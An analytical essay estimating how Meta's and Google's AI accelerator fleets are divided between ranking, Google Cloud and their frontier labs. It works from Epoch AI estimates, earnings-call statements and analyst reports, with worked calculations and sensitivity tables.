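### What Facebook measured before the language-model boom

Facebook, as Meta was then called, published more direct measurements in June 2019. Gupta and colleagues reported that recommendation models used about 79% of the processor time for AI inference in one of its production data centres, with three types of model alone accounting for 65%. *Cross-Stack Workload Characterization of Deep Recommendation Systems* (2020) cited a similar figure of over 80% for Facebook's data centres in general.

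The share was lower in training. In November 2020, Acun, Murphy and colleagues reported in *Understanding Training Efficiency of Deep Learning Recommendation Models at Scale* that recommendation models used more than 50% of Facebook's AI training time. Training capacity for these models had quadrupled in 18 months, and the number of training runs had grown sevenfold.

To combine the two shares, one needs to know how much of Facebook's AI computing went to each activity. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites a 2022 article by Facebook researchers that divided the electricity for AI into 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. If recommendation made up 79% of inference and 50% of the rest, its overall share would be:

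0.70 × 79% + 0.30 × 50% ≈ 70%

The 70% figure is only a rough indication, since it mixes different years and combines processor time with electricity. It also describes a very different fleet, because Facebook ran its inference on CPUs in 2019 and still trained most recommendation models on them in 2020, when the embedding tables needed more memory than GPUs had. The chips that Epoch AI counts did little of this work. Language models were also too small then to need much of the hardware. The figure can't be applied to Meta's GPUs in 2025, but it shows that ranking was already Facebook's main use of AI computing before ChatGPT appeared.

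### How far ranking and language models overlap

Ranking models resemble language models in how they scale, as well as in their use of the transformer. Xiong and colleagues found that their ads model improved predictably as they made it larger and gave it longer histories, following the same kind of curve as language models. The improvement depended on giving the model information about what the content meant. Findings like this give Meta a reason to keep adding computing power to ranking, just as similar curves encouraged AI labs to build larger language models.

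Yet Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told a Morgan Stanley conference on 4 March 2026 that language models were "not a big part of the work" in its main ranking systems. According to Digiday's *‘Not a big part of the work’*, Li said that Meta didn't yet generally use language-model architecture for ranking and that doing so was longer-term research. That seems to contradict Meta's engineers, who call GEM "LLM-inspired" and describe LLaTTE as an "LLM-style" transformer. Li most likely meant models like those behind chatbots, which learn from text and can reason about what a post says. GEM uses some of the same components, but combines them with embedding tables and learns mainly from people's behaviour.

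Li named two exceptions. Threads, Meta's text-based social network, was further ahead in using language models for ranking. Meta also used language models to judge who might like a post or video before many people had reacted to it. If Meta Superintelligence Labs built those models, this second use is as hard to classify as the Gemini summaries in Google's search results.

The two groups of engineers also share much of their infrastructure. Steiner said they work together on data centres, hardware and the software that trains models. In 2023, Lapukhov and Björlin were already planning a single data-centre design for both kinds of work, starting in 2025. If Meta followed that plan, the design of a new building is weak evidence of which group will use it, and Meta can move capacity between the groups as its priorities change.

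## How Meta divides its fleet between ranking and frontier models

Meta doesn't publish how it divides its accelerators between ranking and Meta Superintelligence Labs, its frontier lab. Epoch AI estimated that the lab had about half of the running fleet at the end of 2025, and considered anything from a third to four-fifths plausible. The estimate relied on statements Meta's executives made to investors and a few guesses by outside analysts. Most of the executives' statements were about spending, future plans or a single model, so converting them into a share of the fleet requires further assumptions.

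### What Meta has told investors

Meta has used some of its spare computing power for its apps. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that extra capacity had proved "extremely valuable" in the past for scaling products like Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook. She didn't say how many chips this involved, or when. Her remark suggests that Meta's stated reason for buying chips doesn't reliably predict how it will use them later.

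Early in 2024, Meta forecast that it would have the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s by the end of the year. The forecast covered the whole company, including the chips that rank posts and ads, so it doesn't show the split between ranking and frontier models. The total is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned the equivalent of about 829,000 H100s at the end of 2024, including 603,000 from Nvidia, and that about 562,000 were running. Meta may have counted only its Nvidia chips or only the installed ones, or it may have bought more than it expected.

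Late that year, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s and said it would train frontier models on them. This is the most direct evidence of the lab's hardware, because it includes both the number of chips and their purpose. The cluster was about 18% of everything Meta had running. The lab also needed chips for experiments and for serving its models, so its share was probably higher. However, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, for the never-released Llama 4 Behemoth, used only 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI guesses that Meta didn't share the cluster with its ranking teams.

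On its first-quarter 2025 earnings call, Meta said that the growth in its capital expenditure would go to both generative AI and the core business, "with the majority of overall CapEx supporting the core". *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) quotes this remark and gives Meta's focus on its core business as one reason its language models were disappointing. Meta was describing one year's planned spending, before it began its expensive hiring campaign for Superintelligence Labs.

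In October 2025, Li said on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that capital expenditure would grow in 2026 because of the lab, AI for the core business and non-AI spending, and that the lab's needs were growing the most. Three months later, Meta forecast spending of $115–135 billion for 2026. The midpoint is about $53 billion more than it spent in 2025. If Li meant growth in dollars, the lab's part of that increase could be as little as about $18 billion, since the largest of three parts can be only slightly more than a third of the total.

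On the same call, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the apps and ads business as "compute-starved" because Meta was using a lot of its resources "to advance future things". This is better evidence than the spending figures because it concerns how Meta allocates computing power. It suggests that the lab was getting some chips the apps and ads business could have used, but it doesn't show that the lab had more chips overall. A business that could profitably use twice its present hardware would be short of computing power even if it already had most of the fleet.

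On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (January 2026), Li said that Meta had doubled the number of GPUs training GEM, its largest ads model, during the last quarter of 2025. Li didn't give the starting number, so this may not have been a big shift towards ranking. Suppose GEM finished the year on 5,000 GB200s, or about 12,650 H100e. Doubling would have added about 6,300 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Meta acquired about 1.5 million H100e during 2025, an average of 370,000 per quarter, so GEM's increase would have been less than 2% of an average quarter's purchases.

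Li also said that Andromeda, the system that picks out candidate ads, could now run on Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips, and had become almost three times as efficient. Meta could therefore serve the same ad traffic with little more than a third of the computing power. Because Andromeda can run on all three kinds of chip, it is also harder to infer a chip's use from its manufacturer. For example, the AMD chips that made up about a fifth of Meta's fleet at the end of 2025 can now be used to pick out ads.

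On its *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) in April, Meta raised its spending forecast for the year to $125–145 billion. Most of the increase was due to higher component prices, especially for memory, so Meta would not get much more computing power for the extra money. Li said that the investments would support training future models and, "most importantly", provide the inference capacity to run AI agents for billions of people. Serving those agents counts towards the lab share but not the development share. The lab could therefore take more of the fleet while using a smaller part of it to build models.

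Zuckerberg came closest to describing the split in July 2026, when he said that "a substantial amount of the compute" went towards training models so that Meta could be a leading lab, but he gave no percentage. Meta said the rest went to improving the core business, new consumer products, agents for businesses, developer tools and an API that lets outside programmers use Meta's models. That list includes both ranking and serving the lab's models, so even an exact figure for "the rest" wouldn't give the lab's share. Li added that Meta was still short of computing power, including for the core business.

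Meta released its results for the third quarter of 2026 on 21 October. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that capital expenditure had nearly doubled from $19.4 billion a year earlier. As before, this total combines spending on chips for the lab, chips for ranking, buildings and ordinary servers.

How much of Meta's compute goes to frontier models also depends on what counts as one. In the results announcement from Meta (2026), Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder, launched that quarter, "our first frontier model". A year earlier, he had looked forward to putting a frontier model into Meta AI, the company's assistant, which more than a billion people already used each month. By Zuckerberg's standard, the chips that ran Meta AI at the end of 2025 weren't serving a frontier model. Epoch AI includes them in the lab's total because it counts everything the lab does.

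### Why most of the spending can be a minority of the compute

The core business's majority share of Meta's capital expenditure includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as on the ordinary servers that store photos and deliver messages. These servers add no accelerators, so the early-2025 remark doesn't show that ranking got most of Meta's AI computing power that year.

Epoch AI gives a counterexample in which Meta spends 100 units, 70 of them on AI, and the core business receives 51 of the 100. If all 30 non-AI units support the core business, its other 21 units go to ranking and other AI for the core business. Those 21 units are 30% of the AI spending, and generative AI gets the remaining 49.

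The general rule, as long as all non-AI spending supports the core business, is:

ranking's share of AI spending = (core share − non-AI share) ÷ AI share

The result is very sensitive to both unknown numbers:

| AI's share of capex | Core gets 51% | Core gets 60% | Core gets 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 39% | 50% | 69% |
| 70% | 30% | 43% | 64% |
| 60% | 18% | 33% | 58% |

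If AI accounts for 70% of spending, the core business must receive more than 65% of the total for ranking to get most of the AI money. Meta said only "the majority", which could mean 51% or 90%, so the remark is compatible with either a large or a small lab. It does rule out that generative AI was receiving nearly all of Meta's investment.

Meta's wording also distinguished growth in spending from total spending. Suppose a company spent 30 units last year, all on its core business, and spends 70 this year, with 36 going to the core and the rest to generative AI. The core still gets a majority of this year's total, but generative AI gets 34 of the 40 additional units, or 85% of the growth. A reader who applied "majority" to the new spending would wrongly conclude that most of the growth went to the core.

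Even an exact split of the AI spending wouldn't show how Meta's running fleet is divided. Some of the money buys land, buildings and power equipment for chips that will arrive in later years. Some of it goes to MTIA chips, which Epoch AI leaves out of its count. If the core business spent heavily on those, its share of the counted chips would be smaller than its share of the money. The fleet at the end of 2025 also included hundreds of thousands of H100e that Meta bought in earlier years, when it may have divided its purchases differently.

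### The outside estimates

In mid-2025, industry analysts estimated on a podcast that recommender systems used 50–60% of Meta's GPUs. The estimate is more relevant than most of what Meta has said because it concerns chips instead of spending. But Epoch AI describes the remarks as off-hand, and the analysts gave no method that anyone could check.

The 40–50% that the remarks imply is also a share of GPUs, not of computing power. The lab's share in H100e would be higher if the lab had more of the newer chips, and lower if ranking had more of them.

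SemiAnalysis estimated that roughly half of the computing power Meta added in 2025 went to Superintelligence Labs. The estimate comes from the firm's industry models, so it probably has more work behind it than a podcast remark. According to Patel and colleagues, SemiAnalysis tracks individual data-centre projects and has sources inside Meta's infrastructure organization. They describe Prometheus, a training cluster in Ohio that is planned to reach a gigawatt, and Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana that they expect to have more than 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in its first phase. This kind of evidence is better for showing how much Meta is building and how soon it will be ready than for showing which teams use the chips, especially in buildings that could house either ranking or frontier-model work. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed figures to subscribers, so it is hard for others to check how it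 arrived at half.

The estimate covers only the chips that Meta added that year, so it needs another step to become a share of the fleet. By Epoch AI's figures, Meta's running fleet grew from 562,000 to 1.72 million H100e during 2025, which means that about 67% of it was new. If the lab had half of the new chips and 45% of the older ones (Epoch AI's central estimate for the end of 2024), its overall share was:

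0.67 × 50% + 0.33 × 45% ≈ 48%

If the lab's only older chips were the 100,000 H100s in the frontier cluster, or 18% of the earlier fleet, the result is about 40%. The lower figure may be closer to SemiAnalysis's view, because Epoch AI notes that it attributed surprisingly little compute to the lab in 2024. The meaning of that attribution is unclear, though, since the lab didn't yet have its present name. The calculation also assumes that Meta didn't move older GPUs from ranking to the lab.

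In May 2026, Epoch AI summarized the outside estimates for mid-2025 as a roughly even split between ranking and frontier AI. All three estimates are close to half, but Epoch considered the podcast remarks and the SemiAnalysis estimate when choosing its range, so its range doesn't independently confirm them. The analysts may also have relied on some of the same sources.

### Epoch AI's calculation for the end of 2025

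Epoch AI multiplies Meta's running fleet by the lab's share and adds the compute that Meta rented. Its central values and 90% intervals are:

| Step | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Running fleet | 1.72 million H100e | 1.31–2.29 million |
| Lab's share of it | 52% | 33–81% |
| Lab's part of the running fleet | 892,000 H100e | 531,000–1.52 million |
| Rented compute | 91,000 H100e | 0–279,000 |
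| Lab's total | 996,000 H100e | 606,000–1.64 million |

The lab therefore had about a million H100e, somewhat less than Google DeepMind or OpenAI by Epoch AI's central estimates.

The lab's share of the fleet is the main source of uncertainty about how much compute it gets. If the running fleet is fixed at 1.72 million H100e, a share between 33% and 81% gives the lab between 570,000 and 1.39 million H100e, a 2.5-fold range. If the share is fixed at 52% and the fleet size varies, the lab gets between 680,000 and 1.19 million, a 1.75-fold range. Knowing the exact fleet size would therefore narrow the overall range only from 2.9-fold to 2.5-fold, while knowing the exact share would narrow it to 1.75-fold.

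Epoch AI chose its range for the share to reflect that Meta clearly cares about both ranking and the lab, whereas the other inputs come from measurements or prices. The range is wide enough to be reasonable, but giving its middle value to two digits overstates its precision. If ranking had 60% of the fleet, the lab would have 40% of 1.72 million, or about 690,000 H100e, before adding rented compute. That is well inside Epoch AI's interval, and nothing Meta has said rules it out.

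For simplicity, Epoch AI also assumes that the lab uses all of the rented compute. But Li told investors in January 2026 that demand for computing power was growing across the company and that Meta was adding cloud capacity to meet it, without reserving that capacity for frontier models. If the ranking teams used some of the rented chips, or took over older GPUs that the lab no longer needed, the lab's total would be lower.

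### How far the turn to Superintelligence Labs could move the split

Zuckerberg promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher". Compute per researcher is little help in estimating the lab's total, because a small team can have a lot of compute per person. Epoch AI notes that Zuckerberg may also have meant only the chips researchers use for experiments, excluding those for full training runs and serving.

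The change of priorities came too late to affect the whole fleet of 2025. If Meta's running fleet grew at a steady rate that year, it had about 980,000 H100e in the middle of the year, or 57% of the year-end total. The remaining 43% started work in the second half. Suppose that the podcast remarks were right and that the lab had 45% of the computing power in mid-2025. Its share at the end of the year would then depend on how Meta divided the newer chips:

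| Lab's part of the chips added in the second half | Lab share at year-end |
|---|---|
| 17% | 33% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 61% | 52% |
| 100% | 69% |

Epoch AI's central estimate would require the lab to get about 61% of the new chips, which is plausible for a company that had just made frontier AI a priority. To reach 81%, the top of Epoch AI's range, the lab would have needed every new chip and a large number of older GPUs taken from ranking. That seems unlikely while Meta was doubling the hardware for GEM and reporting better results from its ads models. The podcast remarks are too casual to rule out 81%, but they make the upper part of the range less plausible than the middle.

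Most of the lab's growth in 2025 would have happened without any change in priorities. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier compute rose fourfold, from 248,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 996,000 a year later. Meta's running fleet tripled over the same period. If the lab's share had stayed at 45%, the lab would still have ended the year with about 770,000 H100e of Meta's own chips. Epoch AI raised its assumed share to 52% for 2025 partly because of Meta's shift towards the lab, so the increase isn't independent evidence of that shift.

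No comparable estimate exists for late 2026. Meta's lab has since released several models, beginning with Muse Spark in April, and serving them takes chips. Some of the lab's work also directly supports ranking. By July 2026, language models were processing every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram to identify its topic and tone, and Meta had begun using the lab's Muse models for some of this work. An analyst who classifies chips by who built the model would assign the chips running Muse models to the lab, even though they help rank posts. The lab's share could then rise simply because Meta replaced a model built elsewhere with a Muse model. This work may use a modest amount of compute, because a model needs to analyse a post only once, while the ranking systems score it again for each person who might see it.

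Meta's own MTIA chips complicate the count further. Meta said in *Infrastructure Explained* (June 2026) that thousands of GPUs for training and MTIA chips for billions of daily inferences had made Muse Spark possible. If MTIA chips now serve the lab's models, a count that excludes them misses some of the lab's compute as well as some of ranking's, so including them might raise or lower the lab's share.

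### The compute Meta rents and might sell

In the second half of 2025, Meta made several large deals to rent computing power. Epoch AI lists four that were publicly reported:

| Cloud company | Reported value | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle (unconfirmed) | $20 billion, length unknown | $3.3 billion if it runs for six years |
| CoreWeave | $14.2 billion to the end of 2031 | $2.3 billion |
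| Google | $10 billion over six years | $1.7 billion |
| Nebius | $3 billion over five years | $0.6 billion |

Little of this capacity seems to have been available by the end of the year. CoreWeave's chief executive said that its part would start in 2026, and it began slowly. CoreWeave had about $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Its two largest customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 65% of that, and no other customer provided more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying at most $200 million per quarter, or $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate. At Epoch AI's price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would pay for no more than 68,000 H100e.

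Epoch AI estimates a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was working at the end of 2025. That estimate may be too high. Meta named spending on outside clouds as one reason its infrastructure costs grew faster in the third quarter, and mentioned cloud spending again for the fourth. Some of that money may have gone to ordinary servers, but the spending makes it less likely that Meta had no rented capacity working.

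Rented capacity has become much more important since then. In January 2026, Li expected Meta to remain short of computing power for much of the year and to rely on cloud capacity until more of its own data centres opened. In April, Meta reported that its contractual commitments had risen by $107 billion in one quarter because of new cloud deals and infrastructure purchases, but it didn't separate the two. If half of the increase was for cloud services over six years, Meta would pay about $9 billion a year for them, more than for all four of the 2025 deals combined.

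The effect on the split depends on who gets the rented chips. At full scale, the 2025 deals would supply roughly 640,000 H100e at Epoch AI's price. Added to the fleet that Meta was running at the end of 2025, they would make a total of 2.36 million. If the lab got all of them, its share of that total would be:

(0.89 million + 0.64 million) ÷ 2.36 million ≈ 65%

If ranking got all of them, the lab's share would fall to 38%, even though the lab would have as many chips as before. An estimate for 2026 that leaves out rented compute could therefore be too high or too low.

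Meta also uses some computing power outside its fleet and cloud contracts when it uses other companies' AI models. Zuckerberg said in April 2026 that Meta's product teams had built prototypes with such models, and in July Li cited the cost of using them as one reason for higher expenses. The chips that run these models should be counted in the totals of the labs that built them.

Zuckerberg told investors in October 2025 that other companies asked almost every week to buy computing power from Meta or pay for access to one of its models, but that Meta hadn't yet agreed. By July 2026, Meta was selling access to Muse Spark through its API and considering whether to sell computing power directly. It had received offers for computing power well above what it had paid, though it was still renting capacity from others. Zuckerberg expected selling "intelligence" to be more profitable than selling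 computing power, and thought it would be foolish to sell all of Meta's compute for a short-term profit.

These two ways of making money would affect the lab's share differently. If Meta took 100,000 H100e from the lab at the end of 2025 and rented them to another company, the lab's share of the running fleet would drop from 52% to 46%. If Meta took them from ranking instead, the lab's share wouldn't change. If the customer paid to use Muse Spark rather than rent chips, the lab's chips would still count toward its share, because they would be serving one of its own models.

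## How Google divides its fleet between Cloud, its own products and DeepMind

Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which gives analysts a firmer starting point than anything Meta has disclosed. DeepMind's share is still uncertain. Epoch AI's central estimate is 46% of the running fleet at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 32% to 67%.

### What Google has said

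The 2025 figure comes from a forecast. In spring 2025, Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told a Morgan Stanley conference that Google expected to give Cloud around half of its computing capacity that year, according to an article that Epoch AI quotes. Google had forecast about $75 billion of capital expenditure for the year but spent $91 billion. If Cloud received more or less than half of the extra money, the final split may not have been even.

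Ashkenazi said in February, on the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that Cloud would get "just over half of our ML compute" in 2026. At another Morgan Stanley conference in March, Ashkenazi put the share at "approximately half or just over half", according to Alphabet's transcript (2026). On a call in July, an analyst asked whether the allocation between Search, model training and Cloud had changed. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, listed priorities in order but gave no percentages, according to AllMind AI's transcript.

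In February and March, Ashkenazi was explaining how Google decides where to invest, so "half" might describe the chips Google was adding rather than everything it was running. For the end of 2025 this makes little difference, because most of the fleet was new. Epoch AI estimates that it grew from 960,000 to 3.42 million H100e during the year, so 72% of it was less than a year old. If Cloud had half of the new chips but only 30% of the older ones, its overall share would be:

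0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 30% ≈ 44%

Google also hasn't said what unit its "half" is measured in, which could matter more. Alphabet says it uses mostly TPUs for its own work, and SemiAnalysis estimated that computing power costs 44% less on the newest TPUs than on Nvidia chips. If that saving applies to all of Google's TPUs, and all of its Nvidia chips (1.23 million of the 4.98 million H100e it owned) serve Cloud, then half of the fleet by cost would give Cloud those chips and about 770,000 H100e of TPUs. That is only 40% of Google's computing power, below the 45–55% that Epoch AI allows for.

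### What each half contains

Outside customers rent much of the Cloud half. On the February call, Alphabet listed leading AI labs, the trading firm Citadel Securities, Mercedes-Benz and governments among the users of its accelerators. Anthropic is one of the largest customers, and OpenAI and Meta both signed up in 2025.

Google Cloud also sells Gemini to businesses, both through an API and through subscriptions to Gemini Enterprise, which had more than 8 million paid seats by February 2026. The chips that run Gemini for these customers count towards DeepMind's lab share, while those that run Claude for Cloud's customers count towards Anthropic's.

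Google uses the internal half for DeepMind's research and training and for serving Gemini to the public. The Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025, and Gemini also powers AI Overviews and AI Mode, the conversational version of Search. The internal half must also support ranking for Search, ads and YouTube, along with Google's other products.

Gemini is becoming harder to separate from these older systems. Google's business chief, Philipp Schindler, said in February that the company had introduced Gemini models almost monthly for two years to help its ad systems understand what people were searching for. These models are as hard to classify as the Muse models that Meta uses to analyse posts.

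### From the split to DeepMind's share

Each half contributes its size multiplied by the fraction of it that DeepMind's work uses:

lab share = Cloud share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + internal share × DeepMind's part of the rest

For the end of 2025, Epoch AI uses central values of 50% for the Cloud share, 35% for DeepMind's part of Cloud and 57% for its part of the rest:

0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 17.5% + 28.5% = 46%

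Applied to the 3.42 million H100e that Google was running, these values divide the fleet as follows:

| | DeepMind and its models | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 0.60 million | 1.11 million | 1.71 million |
| Internal | 0.97 million | 0.74 million | 1.71 million |
| Total | 1.57 million | 1.85 million | 3.42 million |

Epoch AI's published median for DeepMind is 1.58 million.

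With an even split, DeepMind has more than half of the fleet only if the Gemini chips in Cloud outnumber the chips that Google's other products use. In the table, there are 0.60 million Gemini chips in Cloud, and the other products use 0.74 million chips. Epoch AI thinks it is more likely that the other products use more, but the two numbers are close and both are uncertain.

The table also shows that two errors nearly cancel when people assume that DeepMind gets the half of Google's compute that doesn't go to Cloud. This common shortcut leaves out the Gemini chips in Cloud and wrongly includes the chips that rank search results and ads, but its answer, 50%, is close to Epoch AI's 46%. Correcting only the second error would give 28.5%.

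### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time across Epoch AI's 90% range, and leaving the others at their central values, gives these results:

| Input | Range | Lab share | DeepMind's compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud share | 45–55% | 45–47% | 1.54–1.61 million |
| DeepMind's part of Cloud | 20–61% | 39–59% | 1.32–2.02 million |
| DeepMind's part of the rest | 40–81% | 38–58% | 1.28–1.98 million |
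| Running fleet | 2.62–4.55 million | 46% | 1.21–2.09 million |

Cloud's share of the fleet, the one number Google has disclosed, affects the estimate of DeepMind's share least. Moving ten percentage points of the fleet from internal use to Cloud lowers DeepMind's share by only about two points, because DeepMind's models use a good part of the hardware in both. Even if Cloud had 40% of the computing power, as in the example based on cost, DeepMind's share would be 48%. Google could therefore narrow the estimate far more by disclosing how much of Cloud's hardware serves Gemini than by giving a more precise figure for Cloud's share.

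DeepMind's share would be 30% if both of its parts were at the bottom of their ranges and 71% if both were at the top. Epoch AI's interval is slightly narrower because both parts are unlikely to be so extreme at once. However, Epoch AI assumes that the two tend to be high or low together, with a correlation of 50%. If they were unrelated, the interval would be roughly 29 percentage points wide instead of 35.

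Epoch AI had no Cloud figure for the end of 2024, so it widened its 2025 range and arrived at a central estimate of 44% for DeepMind's share, or 420,000 H100e. It calls this "a fairly unprincipled guess". On these estimates, DeepMind's compute appears to have grown almost fourfold in 2025, mostly because Google's fleet grew. Since the 2024 share was based on the 2025 range, the estimates provide no independent evidence that Google gave DeepMind a larger share.

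### How much of Cloud runs Gemini

Epoch AI arrives at 35% by comparing Google with its rivals. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranked Anthropic first in sales of AI to businesses, followed by OpenAI and Google. Anthropic probably had less than 1 million H100e for serving all its customers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI therefore reasons that business use of Gemini needed less than 1 million H100e, and probably less than half of Cloud's hardware.

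Epoch AI's other figures suggest a tighter limit. It estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e and that more than half of its compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. That leaves less than about 600,000 H100e for serving, which is 35% of Google's Cloud half. By this reasoning, 35% is closer to a maximum than a middle value. The comparison is loose, though, because the ranking is based on sales, and Google may use more computing power per dollar of sales, since its most popular models among businesses are the low-priced Flash versions.

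Cloud's revenue also suggests a lower figure for DeepMind's share. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, estimated that renting out infrastructure made up more than 80% of Google Cloud's AI business in early 2026. That leaves less than 20% for selling access to models, including Claude. Cloud companies earn higher margins from selling model access than from renting chips, so Gemini's share of the hardware could be smaller than its share of the revenue. If DeepMind's part of Cloud's compute was 20%, its share of Google's whole fleet would be 38.5%, or 1.32 million H100e.

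A rough calculation from traffic gives a similar picture. In February 2026, Pichai said that API customers were sending Google's own models over 10 billion tokens (pieces of text or other data) per minute. Suppose that each token takes 200 billion operations, as it would in a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, and that the chips run at 10% of their peak speed. Both numbers are illustrative, since Google doesn't publish either:

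- 10 billion ÷ 60 seconds ≈ 167 million tokens per second
- 167 million × 200 billion operations ≈ 33 quintillion operations per second
- 33 quintillion ÷ (1,979 trillion × 10%) ≈ 170,000 H100e

That is about 10% of the Cloud half. A model three times as large would need 500,000 H100e. Google also needs chips for Gemini Enterprise and spare capacity for busy hours, so 35% is possible, but the calculation doesn't imply a figure that high.

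If the figure is low, however, outside customers would have to be using the rest of Cloud's chips, which at 20% would be about 1.37 million H100e. In Epoch AI's model of Anthropic, a little over half of the power goes to Amazon's Trainium chips, and the remaining chips, from Nvidia and Google, supply about 650,000 H100e. Even if Anthropic had rented all of those from Google, other customers would have had to use more than 700,000 H100e, which is more than Epoch AI estimates for all of xAI at the time. This is possible, since Google has many customers, but most of them are much smaller than a frontier lab.

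Pichai's description suggests a higher figure than the revenue estimate. On a call with analysts in July 2026, he said that "even for most cloud customers", Google was using its TPUs and GPUs "mainly for serving our models". He and the estimate could both be right if most customers buy Gemini while a few very large ones rent most of the hardware. Pichai also had a reason to emphasize Google's own models, because analysts were asking whether Gemini could keep up with its rivals. His remark is a good reason not to assume that Cloud's chips are almost all rented out, but it doesn't establish that Gemini uses most of them.

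### How much of the rest goes to DeepMind

DeepMind's share of the internal half is at least as uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at 40% to 80%, based partly on Alphabet's spending on shared AI research. That spending is weak evidence that DeepMind's research alone used around 1 million H100e, which would be well over half of the internal chips, not counting any that serve the Gemini app or AI Overviews.

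Google's priorities also suggest that DeepMind gets a large share of its compute. In 2023, Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of the search business, and the company owned enough hardware to give DeepMind as much as OpenAI had. In July 2026, Pichai said that the first priority in allocating TPUs was "what we need to compete at the frontier", with Search, YouTube and Cloud after it. Google was then using a lot of its compute to train Gemini 4. But we can't work out DeepMind's share from this order of priorities, because it might need a fifth of the chips or most of them.

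The main reason to think DeepMind gets a smaller part is that Google has many other uses for accelerators. Its ads brought in about $82 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and viewers watched YouTube's short videos over 200 billion times a day. If Google's older products needed as much hardware as Meta's ranking systems, or about 830,000 H100e by Epoch AI's central estimate, DeepMind would be left with 52% of the internal half, and its overall share would be 43%. This is only a plausibility check, because the estimate for Meta is largely a guess and the two companies' systems differ.

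SemiAnalysis made a much higher estimate. According to Epoch AI, it attributed roughly 40% of all Google's compute capacity to DeepMind's training, which presumably includes research. Google doesn't count this work as part of Cloud, so all of it has to fit into the internal half:

| Use | Share of Google's compute |
|---|---|
| Cloud, according to Google | 50% |
| DeepMind training and research, according to SemiAnalysis | 40% |
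| Left for consumer Gemini, Search, ads, YouTube, Waymo and the rest | 10% |

The last row of the table equals about 340,000 H100e of the 3.42 million in the fleet. That capacity would have to run AI features for billions of people and one of the world's two largest online advertising businesses. Training and research alone would also give DeepMind 80% of the internal half, at the top of Epoch AI's range. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate for Gemini in Cloud would bring DeepMind's share of the whole fleet to 57.5%, before counting any consumer use.

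The two figures may differ because SemiAnalysis counted power where Google counted dollars, or because it used a different date. Alphabet also says it moves its TPUs to wherever it needs them, so analysts could reasonably disagree on how to classify a chip that might serve users during the day and train models at night. Epoch AI describes the 40% as a share of total capacity; the figures would not conflict if it were a share of internal capacity only. Google's figure deserves more weight because its finance chief gave it to investors more than once, while SemiAnalysis hasn't published its method. The 40% is still a reason to take the upper part of Epoch AI's range seriously.

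### What Google's TPUs used to run

Google has published direct measurements of its TPUs' work, but they are old. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU, which could run trained models but not train them. In July 2016, 61% of its work was on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network that Google used for tasks such as search ranking. Another 29% was on recurrent networks, which process sequences and were then common in translation, and 5% was on convolutional networks, which were used for images.

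A later paper, *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023), reported how training on Google's fourth-generation TPUs was split by model type in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Transformers had reached 57%, including 31% for large language models. Recommendation models and other multilayer perceptrons took 24%, convolutional networks 12% and recurrent networks 2%.

These figures classify chips by the type of model, so they don't show how much DeepMind used. Many of the transformers were smaller language models like those Google uses to interpret searches. The 2022 figures also cover only training, on one generation of TPU. Still, they show that large language models were already a major use of Google's training hardware before the commercial race began, and that recommendation models used about a quarter of it. Two years earlier, recommendation had made up a much larger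 share of Facebook's training.

### How the split may have moved in 2026

Cloud's share of the fleet may not have grown as fast as its revenue, because some of that revenue comes from selling complete TPU systems. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reported Cloud revenue of $30.7 billion for the third quarter, about twice as much as a year earlier, and sales of these systems were "a meaningful contributor" to that growth. Google began delivering them to customers' own data centres in the second quarter. Cloud books the revenue, but the chips leave Google's fleet, so they count towards neither Cloud's share nor the share Google uses itself.

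Pichai presented these sales as a way to protect DeepMind's supply. If customers can install TPUs in their own or other companies' data centres, Google can keep more of its own capacity for Gemini. That works only if Google can get enough chips for everyone, because when production is limited, each TPU it sells is one it can't install itself.

Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) took the opposite view in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, published in August. They estimated that Anthropic was buying more than 20% of the TPUs due to ship between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. Anthropic was also renting hundreds of thousands more from Google Cloud, and Anthropic and Meta had committed to rent many hundreds of thousands on top of that over the following six quarters. The rented chips would raise Cloud's share and lower DeepMind's part of Cloud. For example, half a million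 seventh-generation TPUs would supply 1.15 million H100e, a third of the compute Google was running at the end of 2025.

Kan and colleagues argued that long contracts prevent Google from taking these chips back for DeepMind, and that the lab would fall behind as a result. They wrote before Google released Gemini 4, and their article reads more like a case against Google's strategy than a neutral account of its hardware. But regardless of how Gemini performs, the size of the commitments makes it harder to apply Epoch AI's 35% to late 2026.

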